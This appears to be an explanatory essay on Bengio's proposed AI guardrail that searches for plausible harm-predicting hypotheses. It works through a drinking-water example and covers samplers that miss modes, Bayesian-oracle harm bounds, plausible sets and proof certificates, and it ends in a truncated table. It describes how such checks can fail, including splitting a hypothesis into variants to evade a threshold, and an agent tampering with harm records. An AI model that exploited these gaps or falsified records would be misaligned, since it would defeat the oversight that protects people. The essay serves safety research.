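# Searching for plausible hypotheses under which a proposed action is catastrophic

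## Why a safety check should look for hypotheses that predict harm

Before anyone takes a risky action, a safety check can search for plausible hypotheses under which that action would be catastrophic. The evidence about a new drug, a dam or an instruction to an AI system usually fits more than one hypothesis, and those hypotheses can predict very different outcomes. An ordinary risk estimate combines them but may leave out one that predicts disaster, so this method adds a search for a hypothesis that fits the evidence and makes such a prediction. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a check of this kind for advanced AI in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* in February 2024. Little work has tested the whole method since then, so much of the evidence comes from related problems in statistics and machine learning.

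### Hypotheses, harm and the average

A hypothesis, in this setting, is a candidate account of how the world works that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. Some of the literature calls it a theory. Its prior is the probability it has before anyone looks at the data. Bengio suggests a prior that shrinks with length, in proportion to 2^(−L) for a hypothesis that takes L bits to write down, so an account ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. The likelihood is the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data that actually came in. Multiply prior by likelihood, rescale so that all the hypotheses together sum to one, and the result is the posterior:

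P(h | D) ∝ P(h) × P(D | h)

where h is a hypothesis and D the data. The harm event is the yes-or-no outcome that the check exists to prevent, and whoever runs the check has to fix it before the calculation starts.

In an invented example, a city is deciding whether to add a new corrosion inhibitor to its drinking water. The harm event is that the tap water poisons many residents within five years. After a pilot trial, five hypotheses remain.

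| Hypothesis | Posterior | Harm probability if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1: the inhibitor is stable | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.090% |
| h2: it breaks down harmlessly | 0.0779 | 0.01 | 0.078% |
| h3: it releases lead from old pipes | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.200% |
| h4: it forms a toxin in summer heat | 0.002 | 0.95 | 0.190% |
| h5: a far-fetched poisoning story | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.010% |

The last column gives the probability that each hypothesis is true and harm follows. These probabilities add up to 1.57%, which is the average harm probability, or what statisticians call the posterior predictive probability. A guardrail is a check that refuses an action when its estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold. If the city has set the threshold at 1%, the guardrail refuses the inhibitor. Almost nine-tenths of the 1.57% comes from h3 and h4, whose combined posterior probability is 2.2%.

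Suppose the trial ran through one winter, in a new district with plastic pipes. Then h1 and the two alarming hypotheses, h3 and h4, all gave its results the same probability, so neither this trial nor ten more like it would change the odds between them. Bengio makes the general point that even unlimited observational data can fail to single out one causal model (a model of what causes what) if the data do not cover the relevant interventions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that when several explanations fit the data equally well, a neural network that puts all its belief in one of them can do just as well on the usual training objectives as one that spreads its belief among them. A city that trusted h1 alone would put the risk at 0.1%. Averaging over the posterior is better, provided the average includes everything it should.

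### Drawing hypotheses from a sampler

A real safety check has far more than five hypotheses to consider. They may be computer programs or pages of scientific argument, and there are too many to enumerate, so in practice the check uses a sample. An amortized sampler is a neural network trained once to generate hypotheses roughly in proportion to a target distribution, in this case the posterior. Training takes most of the computation, and each new query afterwards takes little. The guardrail draws perhaps a hundred hypotheses, and a harm scorer (a model or rule that estimates how probable harm is if a given hypothesis is true) rates each one. The mean of the ratings is the estimate of the average harm probability.

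Even a sampler that draws exactly from the posterior can give a misleading estimate by chance. The chance that one draw is neither h3 nor h4 is 0.978, so a hundred draws miss both with probability 0.978^100, or 11%. A single draw of h3 among the hundred raises the estimate by only 0.6 percentage points, to a little under 0.8%, which is still below the threshold. When those cases are included, a guardrail using a hundred exact draws approves the inhibitor about one time in three. Taking a few thousand draws makes this kind of error rare.

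Suppose instead that the sampler has never learned to produce h3 and h4. This is called a missed mode: a hypothesis, or a group of similar ones, that has substantial posterior weight but that the sampler almost never generates. The other three hypotheses absorb the missing 2.2%, and the average over them is 0.1779% divided by 0.978, or 0.18%. This is well below the guardrail's threshold, so it approves the inhibitor. A million more draws from the same sampler would estimate the 0.18% more precisely without correcting for the missing hypotheses.

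### Bengio's proposal of February 2024

Bengio divides the task into two parts. The first is to characterise the plausible hypotheses, which means approximating the posterior. The second starts from a context c and a proposed action a, and looks for a hypothesis that satisfies

P(h, harm | a, c, D) > threshold.

The system rejects the action if the search finds a plausible hypothesis that predicts harm. Otherwise, the system may act, with a confidence that depends on the threshold and on how good the approximation is. The correct hypothesis fits the data and is therefore among the plausible ones, so if no plausible hypothesis predicts harm, neither does the correct one. This argument holds only if the space of hypotheses contains a correct account, or at least the best one a human could assemble, and the data are not consistently wrong.

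The joint probability in the test is the posterior of h multiplied by the probability of harm under h, as long as the proposal of an action is not itself evidence about which hypothesis is true. The last column of the table gives this joint probability for the city's case. At a threshold of 1%, h3 alone is enough to reject the inhibitor. At 0.1%, h4 alone would also be enough. The poisoning hypothesis, h5, falls below both thresholds because there is almost no evidence for it, even though harm is certain if it is true.

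*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) offers a thought experiment that shows why the test needs both factors, a hypothesis's plausibility and the harm it predicts. In it, the members of a committee of wise people hold theories that all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' harm estimates, the member who is right may be outvoted. If it uses the highest estimate instead, the true harm probability is guaranteed to be no higher than that estimate. But members of a real committee are not equally credible, and always deferring to the most alarmed one would let the believer in h5 make every decision about the water supply. The test should therefore still look for the worst case, but weight each hypothesis's predicted harm by its plausibility. The paper proves, under stated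 conditions, that versions of this weighted worst case bound the true harm probability.

The test as Bengio wrote it examines hypotheses one at a time, so it can pass an action that a test based on the average harm probability would reject. Suppose the city's chemists split h3 into twenty variants, one for each type of old pipe joint, with equal shares of its posterior. Each variant then has a joint probability of 0.06%, far below the 1% threshold, but the average harm probability stays the same. The obvious fix is to count similar hypotheses together, but someone then has to decide what makes two hypotheses similar.

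Bengio suggests searching by sampling from P(h | harm, a, c, D), the distribution over hypotheses given that the action causes harm. He compares this to the way a person about to do something risky thinks of a worst case that is consistent with everything else they know and is enough to make them hesitate. For the inhibitor, dividing each product in the table by the total of the products gives this distribution. The weights of h3 and h4 are 77% and 12%, compared with 2% and 0.2% in the posterior. Three exact draws from it would miss both hypotheses about 0.15% of the time, while a hundred exact draws from the posterior would miss both 11% of the time. Bengio also mentions a more ambitious approach, which his collaborator David Dalrymple proposes to explore, of proving mathematically that no hypothesis above the threshold exists. Without such a proof, the search has to be good enough that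 finding no such hypothesis is evidence that none exists.

Those three draws assume a sampler that reproduces the harm-conditioned distribution exactly, which is a strong assumption. Bengio intends one network to supply both this distribution and the general posterior, and he notes that a mode missing from the posterior would then be missing from the harm-conditioned distribution too. Conditioning on harm makes a rare hypothesis common, but it can't add one that the network never learned to produce.

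### Three kinds of sampler error

Bengio sorts the mistakes of such a network into missing modes, spurious modes and locally inaccurate probabilities, and he regards them very differently.

He worries least about inaccurate probabilities, where the network has the right hypotheses but gets their weights a little wrong. If it gave h3 a posterior of 1.5% instead of 2%, the city's average would fall to about 1.27% and the guardrail would still block the action. Engineers can estimate errors of this size from the training error, put a confidence interval around the harm probability, and base the decision on its upper end.

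A spurious mode is an incorrect hypothesis that the network treats as plausible. If the sampler gave h5 a weight of 2%, the city might reject a good inhibitor because of a baseless hypothesis. That would be a loss, but nobody would be poisoned, and the correct hypothesis would still be under consideration. Spurious modes also tend to be easy to detect, because the network generates them. When someone checks the bad hypothesis against the data, the mismatch becomes a training signal that lowers its weight.

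Bengio perhaps worries too little about this second kind of error, because a spurious hypothesis can also predict that an action is safe. If the sampler invented a hypothesis in which the inhibitor is harmless and gave it half of the total weight, every other hypothesis would lose half its weight, the average harm probability would drop to 0.78%, and the guardrail would approve the action. The joint probability of h3 would also fall below the threshold, to 0.6%. Bengio's argument that spurious hypotheses merely make the system overcautious is correct when they wrongly predict harm, but a hypothesis that wrongly predicts safety can get a harmful action approved unless someone finds and checks it. Finding it should not be hard, since the sampler generates it often.

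He calls the missed mode the really serious danger. It produces confidently wrong predictions about harm, such as the 0.18% above, and leaves nothing to check. If someone gave the system h3, it would be simple to compute its prior and likelihood, compare the result with the weight the network assigns, and train the network to raise that weight. But the network gives h3 a tiny probability and so does not generate it, which means the correction never happens.

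Bengio concludes that hypotheses should come from a second, more exploratory generator as well as from the current network. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions, has long used such exploration, and he wants to apply it to hypotheses, where a bad trial hurts no one. He also wants to feed the system every theory that humans have written down, so that it can miss only modes that humans have also missed. For the city, adding those theories would probably recover h3, if some water chemist has published on lead and inhibitors, but it would help less with h4 if no one has ever tried this compound in August.

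He adds, as reassurance, that the same posterior is used both to propose and to veto actions, so a theory missing from the veto is also missing from the planning. This makes it harder for a system to deliberately exploit a danger that its guardrail cannot detect. But it doesn't protect against accidents like the city's, where people want longer-lasting pipes and nobody wants lead in the water.

### Why the sampler's own output cannot reveal the gap

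The difficulty arises because most generative models train on examples of what they should produce, but a network learning to sample from a posterior has no such examples. It can only compute the prior times the likelihood for a hypothesis it already has. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the learner to a visually impaired person trying to find all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. The altimeter gives the height only where the person is standing. Analogy with mountains already climbed may suggest where to go next, but the person can't be sure of having found them all without visiting every spot.

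Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, build an object step by step and learn to generate each finished object with probability proportional to a score. Bengio's group regards them as a leading candidate for sampling hypotheses. Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets* that these proportions are guaranteed to be correct only if the network satisfies its training conditions on every possible path, while training enforces them only on the paths it visits. The training loss can therefore look converged while the conditions fail badly on modes that no path has reached. Drawing more samples helps little, because an object that the network reaches with probability ε takes about 1/ε draws to find on average, and ε shrinks exponentially with the number of unlikely steps on the way. A hypothesis that requires three successive choices, each with a probability of one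 in a hundred, takes about a million draws, and a fourth such choice raises that to a hundred million.

The gap can also widen by itself during training. According to *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), the network samples paths to hard-to-reach modes only occasionally, so these paths contribute smaller corrections as their probability falls, and the network drifts further towards the modes it already reaches easily. This happens even when the network nominally gives every object some chance of being sampled.

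The size of the gap depends on the task. On a genomic design problem with 1,024 optima, Younis and colleagues compared ways of dividing a fixed number of trials among 64 parallel learners. Learners that pooled their updates, in effect training one network on larger batches, found 20% of the optima. Independent learners found 31%, and learners that divided the search space among themselves found 39%, so even the best method missed most of the optima. Genomes and artificial grids are not hypotheses about harm, so these percentages don't show how often a safety check would fail. But the cause carries over, because any sampler that learns mainly from its own output will have little evidence about the regions it doesn't sample.

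The standard health checks also fail to detect hypotheses that the sampler never draws. One of them, the effective sample size, is based on the ratio between the probability an object should have and the probability the sampler gives it. The score is near 1 when that ratio is about the same for every object drawn. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, built a target with eight separate clusters and a sampler that reproduced exactly one of them. The score was about 0.99 even though 87% of the target was missing. A sampler that generates only h1, h2 and h5, in exactly the right proportions, would score a perfect 1 because every ratio would be identical, so the city's estimate of 0.18% would pass the check.

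The formal safety case that Bengio's programme has since produced does not cover this failure. LawZero, where Bengio is co-president and scientific director, is developing a system that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which an amortized component called the Explainer proposes statements relevant to a query and a Predictor estimates how probable they are. A guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the predicted probability of harm too far above the probability if no answer were given. The safety argument concerns predictors that endanger people through coordinated errors, of the kind a hidden goal might produce. It explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. An Explainer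 that never proposes a hypothesis because it was not trained enough makes this kind of mistake. The 2024 paper on the Bayesian oracle had already listed efficient search for a cautious theory as an open problem, and so had *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio's summary of that paper for a wider audience.

Xu's results suggest that detecting a gap takes much less computation than closing it, which requires retraining the sampler. Detection requires only one point inside each missing region and a rough estimate of the probability around it. On synthetic targets, a separate search started from many scattered places found both with a few percent of the computation used for training. Xu's procedure relies on slopes and curvatures that a hypothesis written in English does not have, so the city could not use it directly. But the city could still run a separate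 search for missing hypotheses, since one chemist who thinks of lead pipes is enough to show that 0.18% is wrong. A search that finds nothing proves much less, because Xu also shows that for any finite number of queries, there are two targets that look the same at every point queried, even though the sampler misses almost none of one and almost all of the other.

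## What the search must deliver: a veto, a bound or an estimate

The city's chemists might search for harmful hypotheses to find grounds for refusing the inhibitor, to get new hypotheses for retraining a faulty sampler, to estimate the average harm probability, or to set an upper bound on the true probability of harm. How much the search can safely miss depends on which of these purposes it serves.

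Of the three, a veto requires the least searching. If one chemist thinks of h3, the city can check that it fits the trial, work out how much harm it predicts and refuse, even if the search missed other hypotheses. The exact posterior of h3 depends on every other hypothesis, but its odds against h1 depend only on those two. Those odds are 1 to 45, so the posterior of h3 is at most about 2.2%. An incomplete list makes the hypotheses on it look more probable than they are, so it can lead to an unnecessary refusal, but it can't make a danger already found look smaller.

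The sampler can also be retrained one missed hypothesis at a time, since each one that someone supplies corrects it a little, whether or not that hypothesis predicts harm. But a sampler that has learned h3 may still miss h4.

An estimate of the average harm probability can still be usable when the search misses some hypotheses, if their total posterior weight, ε, can be bounded. The sampler that missed h3 and h4 gave an average of 0.18%. The missing hypotheses might predict no harm or certain harm, so the true average lies between (1 − ε) × 0.18% and (1 − ε) × 0.18% + ε. The actual ε was 2.2%, which gives a range of 0.18% to 2.4%. This range contains the correct value, 1.57%, but doesn't settle whether to approve the inhibitor. To approve it at a threshold of 1%, the city would need to show that ε is below about 0.8%. A search that favours harmful hypotheses must also use importance weights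 to correct for oversampling them.

An upper bound on the true harm probability requires the most from the search, because one missing hypothesis can invalidate it. If h4 is correct, the true harm probability is 0.95, and a bound based only on h1, h2 and h3 is too low. No search covers every conceivable hypothesis, so someone has to work out which ones a valid bound must cover. The Bayesian-oracle paper, which Bengio and colleagues presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, does this under each of two assumptions about the data.

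### A bound for independent data

The simpler case is data that are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Each observation is a separate draw from one fixed distribution, as if the city tested the water in randomly chosen homes on randomly chosen days. The hypotheses must also fit in a numbered list, as computer programs do. No two may assign the same probabilities to the observations, and the correct hypothesis, h*, must have a prior above zero. Under these conditions, a theorem Joseph Doob published in 1949 implies that the posterior of h* approaches 1 as data accumulate. After some number of observations N, h* is more probable than any rival and stays that way.

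Write harm(h) for the probability of harm if h is true. Let h_c be the cautious hypothesis for which the product P(h | D) × harm(h) is largest. After N observations,

P(h* | D) × harm(h_c) ≥ P(h_c | D) × harm(h_c) ≥ P(h* | D) × harm(h*)

The first inequality holds because h* has the highest posterior, and the second because h_c has the largest product. Dividing both ends by P(h* | D) gives harm(h_c) ≥ harm(h*). The harm predicted by h_c alone is therefore an upper bound on the true harm. In the city's table, h3 has the largest product, so the bound is 0.6. The guardrail compares this bound with its threshold, whereas Bengio's test of February 2024 compared the product, 1.2%.

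The theorem does not give the size of N, so a guardrail can't determine whether the bound holds yet. If h4 is correct, the city's bound of 0.6 is wrong today. Bengio and colleagues note that the logarithm of the odds between the correct hypothesis and a rival grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation. This amount is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how differently the two predict the data. At present h1 is 450 times as probable as h4, and the natural logarithm of 450 is about 6.1. If each observation favoured h4 by 0.1 on average, h4 would need about sixty observations to catch up. But h1 and h4 predict the same results for the winter trial, so its observations favour h4 by zero. The theorem requires that no two hypotheses agree about the data, so it would not apply to the city however long the trial continued.

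### A bound for any data

An AI agent's data are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it observes next. Without the i.i.d. assumption, the posterior of the correct hypothesis may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall far below its initial value. The second set of bounds relies on this fact.

The proof follows the quantity W = 1 / P(h* | D), which rises when the data count against the correct hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, an observation z multiplies W by M(z) / P(z | h*), where M(z) is the probability of z averaged over all hypotheses by their current posterior weight. Since h* is correct, z occurs with probability P(z | h*), which cancels when one takes the expected value:

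E[new W] = W × Σ P(z | h*) × M(z) / P(z | h*) ≤ W × Σ M(z) = W

The sign is ≤ because the sum on the left covers only observations that are possible under h*. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value.

For example, suppose a coin is fair, the only rival hypothesis is that it always lands heads, and each hypothesis has probability 1/2, so W is 2. If the next toss is heads, the posterior of the correct hypothesis drops to 1/3 and W rises to 3. If it is tails, the rival is refuted and W drops to 1. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the expected value of W after the toss is 2, the same as before it.

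In 1939 Jean Ville proved that a supermartingale that never goes negative has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Bengio and colleagues compare W to a share price that gives no expected profit. If the price had a better than 5% chance of ever rising twentyfold, an investor could expect to profit by buying now and selling at that point. Setting k to 1/δ gives their Proposition 4.2, which states that with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the correct hypothesis never falls below δ times its prior. The guarantee covers all times at once, so with δ at 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior ever falls that low, even if the guardrail runs every day for ten years.

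This guarantee can't be much improved without further assumptions. In the paper's example, one possible first observation has probability δ under the correct hypothesis and probability 1 under its rival, and the two hypotheses agree about everything afterwards. If that observation occurs, the posterior of the correct hypothesis drops to about δ times its prior and stays there. One misleading trial followed by years of data that don't distinguish the hypotheses would have this effect.

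The first harm bound for such data, Proposition 4.3, takes one more step. The true harm equals the correct hypothesis's product divided by its posterior. That product is no larger than the largest product of any hypothesis, and the posterior is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no smaller than δ × P(h*). So

harm(h*) ≤ max over h of [P(h | D) × harm(h)] / (δ × P(h*))

The bound is uninformative here because its denominator is so small. With δ at 0.05 and a prior of 0.001 on the correct hypothesis, the denominator is 0.00005, so the bound multiplies the largest product by 20,000. The city's largest product is 1.2%, which gives an upper limit of 240 on a probability that cannot exceed 1. Even h5 alone, with its product of 0.01%, would give a limit of 2. The factor grows with the length of the correct hypothesis. Under a prior of 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits, a correct hypothesis of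 20 bits raises the factor to about 21 million.

The same arithmetic applies to Bengio's original test. With these values, finding no product above 1% guarantees only that the true harm probability is at most 200, which is no constraint because a probability can't exceed 1. To guarantee a harm probability of at most 1%, the test would need a threshold of one in two million on the product.

### The plausible set

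The stronger bound is the highest unweighted harm among the hypotheses in a plausible set, which excludes those that are too improbable. When hypotheses are ranked from highest to lowest posterior, a hypothesis belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the total posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. For h3 the ratio is 0.02 / 0.9979, or about 2%, so h3 is in the set when α is 0.01 but not when α is 0.05.

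Proposition 4.4 states that if α is smaller than δ × P(h*), then with probability at least 1 − δ the plausible set contains the correct hypothesis, h*, at all times. By the supermartingale argument, the posterior of h* stays at or above δ × P(h*), and so above α, with at least that probability. A hypothesis is in the set if its posterior is at least α times a total that never exceeds 1, so h* always qualifies when this bound holds. The true harm is then no higher than the highest harm that any hypothesis in the set predicts, which is Proposition 4.5.

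For the city, the result depends almost entirely on α. The last column shows how large the prior of the correct hypothesis must be for the guarantee to hold with 95% probability.

| α | Hypotheses kept | Highest harm probability | Prior of the correct hypothesis must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | h1, h2 | 0.01 | 1 (impossible) |
| 0.01 | h1, h2, h3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | h1, h2, h3, h4 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
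| 0.00005 | all five | 1 | 0.001 |

At α = 0.05, the guardrail approves the inhibitor because the worst-case risk, 1%, does not exceed the 1% threshold. A guardrail based on the average risk, 1.57%, would refuse it. So a worst-case rule can be less cautious than an averaging rule if it first discards the worrying hypotheses. At α = 0.00005, the set includes the far-fetched poisoning hypothesis, so the city would have to refuse the inhibitor.

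Choosing an α in between doesn't solve the city's problem. The winter trial did not change the odds among h1, h3 and h4, so the prior of h4 was at most about 0.2%. To be 95% sure of keeping h4 in the set if it is correct, the city needs an α of about 0.0001, and at that level h5 enters the set too. How much caution of this kind an organisation should accept is a separate decision.

The plausible set fails when h3 is split into twenty variants, much as Bengio's original test does. All twenty, at 0.1% each, drop out of the set at α = 0.01, and the bound falls from 0.6 to 0.01 without any new evidence about the water. The theorem still holds, because each variant has a twentieth of h3's prior and so needs a smaller α.

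The paper gives another reason to prefer a wide set. Suppose one hypothesis correctly describes when harm occurs, and another describes when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, the data can't distinguish the two. With a small enough α, the plausible set probably contains both. If the first hypothesis also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block an agent's first attempt to tamper. Blocking the first attempt matters because once an agent has falsified the records, the new data favour the hypothesis about recorded harm.

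### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails based on these bounds in a simulated gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known subset of ten features, and a hidden ten-bit string determines which features are rewarded. An arm's average reward is the number of rewarded features it has, and individual rewards vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible strings is a hypothesis, and all have the same prior. The agent updates its beliefs after every reward and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards.

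The machine explodes and ends the episode if a reward exceeds a limit, which the experimenters set near the average payout they expected from the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore the most dangerous. Each episode lasts at most 25 steps, and the experimenters ran 10,000 of them to compare four guardrails at several harm thresholds. One guardrail uses the true string, which no real guardrail could know. The others use the average harm probability, the harm under the hypothesis with the largest product, and the highest harm in the plausible set. The episode also ends if a guardrail blocks all ten arms.

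With a low threshold, the guardrail that used the true string allowed almost no deaths. At a threshold of 10% it allowed many, mostly because agents took the risk repeatedly. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times dies with probability 93%. The guardrail based on the average allowed no deaths at low thresholds and many at high ones, and generally earned less reward than the one that used the true string.

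The results for the plausible set depended on α, as they did for the city. When α was close to 1, the set contained few hypotheses, so the guardrail rarely blocked anything. The agent earned more but died often, and at the 10% threshold it eventually died so early that its reward also fell. When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every arm, so both deaths and rewards were low. In the middle range it did about as well as the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The guardrail based on the largest product was about as restrictive as a plausible set with a small α, even though this bandit setting violates the assumptions behind its bound.

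A separate run measured how often the plausible-set bound was at least as high as the true harm probability, using an agent that chose arms at random, without explosions or blocking. For larger values of α, the bound held far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, for which an underestimate would have mattered less.

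This experiment is evidence about decision rules, not search, because the computer could evaluate all 1,024 hypotheses and the correct string was always among them. The correct string's prior was 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would require an α below about 1/20,000, and the guardrail already blocked nearly everything when α was close to 0. The plausible set did not clearly outperform the average in this experiment, although the average has no such guarantee.

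### Why a failed search is not a proof

The experiment took the maximum over a complete list of hypotheses. A real guardrail takes it over only the hypotheses its search finds, so the result can't be higher than the maximum over the full list, but it may be lower. The search therefore returns a lower bound on an upper bound, which may be above or below the true harm probability. If the chemists find h1, h2 and h3, they report 0.6. With α at 0.001, the correct value is 0.95, but they can't tell from their list that 0.6 is too low.

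The plausible set is finite, because each new member multiplies the running total of posterior weight by at least 1/(1 − α), and the total can't exceed 1. If h1 has posterior weight 0.9 and α is 0.001, the set has at most 106 members, however many hypotheses exist. But finding them all is difficult because there are astronomically many candidates. Bengio and colleagues warn that approximating this set is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

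*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes the same asymmetry in the testing of AI models. A test that uncovers a dangerous behaviour is good evidence of a safety problem, but a series of tests that finds none gives little confidence about untried prompts, and even skilled attackers can't try every prompt.

Bengio hopes a failed search might stand in for a proof. How far it can do so depends on the search's success rate. Suppose the city thinks there is a 10% chance that a plausible harmful hypothesis exists, and its search would find such a hypothesis, if one exists, nine times out of ten. After a search that finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1.1%. If the search would succeed only one time in ten, the chance falls only to about 9.1%. The success rate is the weak point because people can measure it only on hypotheses they already know, and the ones they worry about may be harder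 to find.

The proof that Dalrymple proposes could be a branch-and-bound certificate. Branch and bound, a standard optimisation technique, divides a space of candidates into regions and calculates a ceiling for each region that no candidate in it can exceed. Here the candidates are hypotheses, and the value being bounded is posterior times harm. If a region's ceiling is below the threshold, the search can discard the region without examining its members. Otherwise it divides the region again. The search stops when it finds a hypothesis above the threshold, which vetoes the action, or when every region has a ceiling below the threshold. In the second case, the certificate is the list of regions with a proof of each ceiling.

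For the city, chemists might first divide the hypotheses by what the inhibitor reacts with. If they can prove that the probability of harm is below 0.1% under any hypothesis in which it reacts with nothing, they can discard that region in one step. The region in which it reacts with metal has a higher ceiling, so they divide it into copper, iron and lead, and the lead branch leads to h3. The method can also handle the twenty variants of h3. If each ceiling limits a region's total posterior weight multiplied by its highest possible harm probability, the sum of the ceilings is an upper bound on the average harm probability, however finely anyone splits the hypotheses.

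Dalrymple wants certificates because they separate finding an answer from checking it. A powerful AI system that nobody trusts can do the searching if it also supplies enough information for a very simple program to confirm the result. For branch and bound, that program checks that the regions cover the whole space and that each ceiling is valid. People then have to trust only the checker and the mathematical model of the world that the proof refers to.

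Useful upper bounds on a hypothesis's posterior are hard to obtain when the hypotheses are arbitrary programs. Suppose an L-bit hypothesis has a prior of 2^(−L), and the best known hypothesis is 30 bits long and gives the data a probability of 2^(−100). The sum of prior times likelihood over all hypotheses is then at least 2^(−130). No hypothesis can give the data a probability above 1, so the posterior of an L-bit hypothesis is at most 2^(130 − L). A threshold of 1% therefore excludes the infinitely many hypotheses of 137 bits or more, but leaves about 10^41 shorter ones. If someone could prove that none of those gives the data a probability above 2^(−95), the threshold would exclude every hypothesis of 42 bits or more and leave about four trillion, but proving that requires knowing a good deal about what short programs can do.

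*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that decide whether a computer may run a given program. It proves that, for any non-trivial class of dangerous programs, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every harmless one, because such an algorithm would solve an undecidable problem. Certificates are still possible, because a guardrail can block everything dangerous by refusing any program it cannot prove safe, but it will also refuse some safe programs.

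Work on certificates continues, though with different priorities. Dalrymple wrote his thesis for a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), whose *Safeguarded AI* page now lists him as a technical advisor. Ammann's new version of the thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* and dated May 2026, describes a shift towards software tools for formal verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Branch and bound is still among the certificates the programme aims to support before it ends in late 2027. But Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be unachievable, and proposes to train neural networks to produce certificates instead. A proof about every plausible account of an unfamiliar chemical would be a good deal harder, since a power grid has known components and well-studied physics.

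### Does the correct hypothesis have any prior weight?

Even a perfect certificate covers only the hypotheses in the space it searches. Every bound in this section assumes that the correct hypothesis is in that space with a prior above zero, and the Bayesian-oracle paper gives an example where it isn't. A coin is fair, but the only hypotheses with any prior weight are that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time (the paper leaves the bias general). Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 7/3, and each tail divides them by the same amount. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of 100 heads or 100 tails is ordinary, and it puts the odds at about 10^37 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis biased that way. As the tosses continue, the posterior never settles. It keeps swinging back and forth, and usually puts almost all its weight on one wrong hypothesis or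 the other.

If those two hypotheses disagreed about harm, the guardrail's verdict would change with them. The paper offers a partial fallback for i.i.d. data, where the posterior concentrates on the available hypotheses that best predict the data. This does not restore the harm bound, because a hypothesis can predict the data well and the harm badly. If h3 were correct but absent from the city's list, h1 would fit the winter results exactly as well as h3 but would put the harm at 0.1%.

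*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a note that the forum LessWrong rejected under its rule against text written with language models, calls it circular to assume that the correct hypothesis is in the space. To know that it is, someone would have to verify that the system's picture of the world is adequate wherever harm is at stake, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish. The source is weak, but the argument doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. It is strongest for a short list like the city's, where h3 is easy to leave out by mistake.

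Bengio's reply is to make the hypothesis space so large that nothing can be left out by mistake. A prior over all computer programs gives some weight to any account of the world that a computer could simulate. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes a similar approach with a different safety theorem, which also depends on the prior weight of the true environment. Its universal prior favours shorter descriptions, much as Bengio's does, and includes every environment that a program can describe, so nobody has to verify that the right one is included.

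This answers the charge of circularity fairly well, but the guarantee then requires a very wide plausible set. A correct hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down has a prior of about 10^(−30). To keep it in the set with 95% probability, α must be below about 4 × 10^(−32), and a set that wide includes almost any catastrophic hypothesis that the data don't flatly contradict. Informative data can raise the correct hypothesis's posterior far above its prior, and a much larger α would then keep it in the set. The theorems for dependent data can't be used to tell when this has happened, and for the city it can't happen until somebody runs a trial in summer, on old pipes.

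Another reply is to change the task. The Bayesian-oracle paper lists as an open problem how to derive bounds from partial explanations, which are closer to the cautious stories people tell about what might go wrong. Such bounds might not need any single hypothesis to describe the whole world correctly. For example, "this chemical dissolves lead" is a good reason to refuse the inhibitor even if the rest of what we believe about chemistry is wrong.

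In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues instead measure safety against the posterior. Their guarantee concerns the harm one could reasonably anticipate from the available evidence, and it does not require the correct hypothesis to have any particular weight. They leave open whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. Under this standard, a system that approved the inhibitor because nothing in its data connected the compound to lead would have met its guarantee, even though the residents would still be drinking water contaminated with lead.

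## Choosing how strongly to weight hypotheses by harm

A search for harmful hypotheses must balance plausibility against harm. If it gives harm too little weight, it behaves like the ordinary sampler and rarely reaches h3 or h4, while too much weight makes it produce mostly stories like h5. Nobody seems to have measured the best balance for hypothesis search, so the case for any setting rests on arithmetic and on experiments with simpler statistical models.

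### The harm-weighted family

A harm-weighted target multiplies the posterior of each hypothesis by the harm probability it predicts, raised to a power β:

T_β(h) = P(h | D) × harm(h)^β / Z(β)

The normalising constant Z(β) is the sum of P(h | D) × harm(h)^β over all hypotheses, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to one. When β is 0, harm(h)^β equals 1 for every hypothesis and the target is simply the posterior. When β is 1, Bayes' rule says that the target is the posterior given that harm occurs:

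P(h | harm, D) = P(h | D) × harm(h) / P(harm | D)

Bengio proposed sampling from this distribution. Its denominator, Z(1), is the city's average harm probability of 1.57%. Other values of β give the following shares.

| β | h1 (stable) | h2 (harmless breakdown) | h3 (lead) | h4 (summer toxin) | h5 (far-fetched) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 7.8% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
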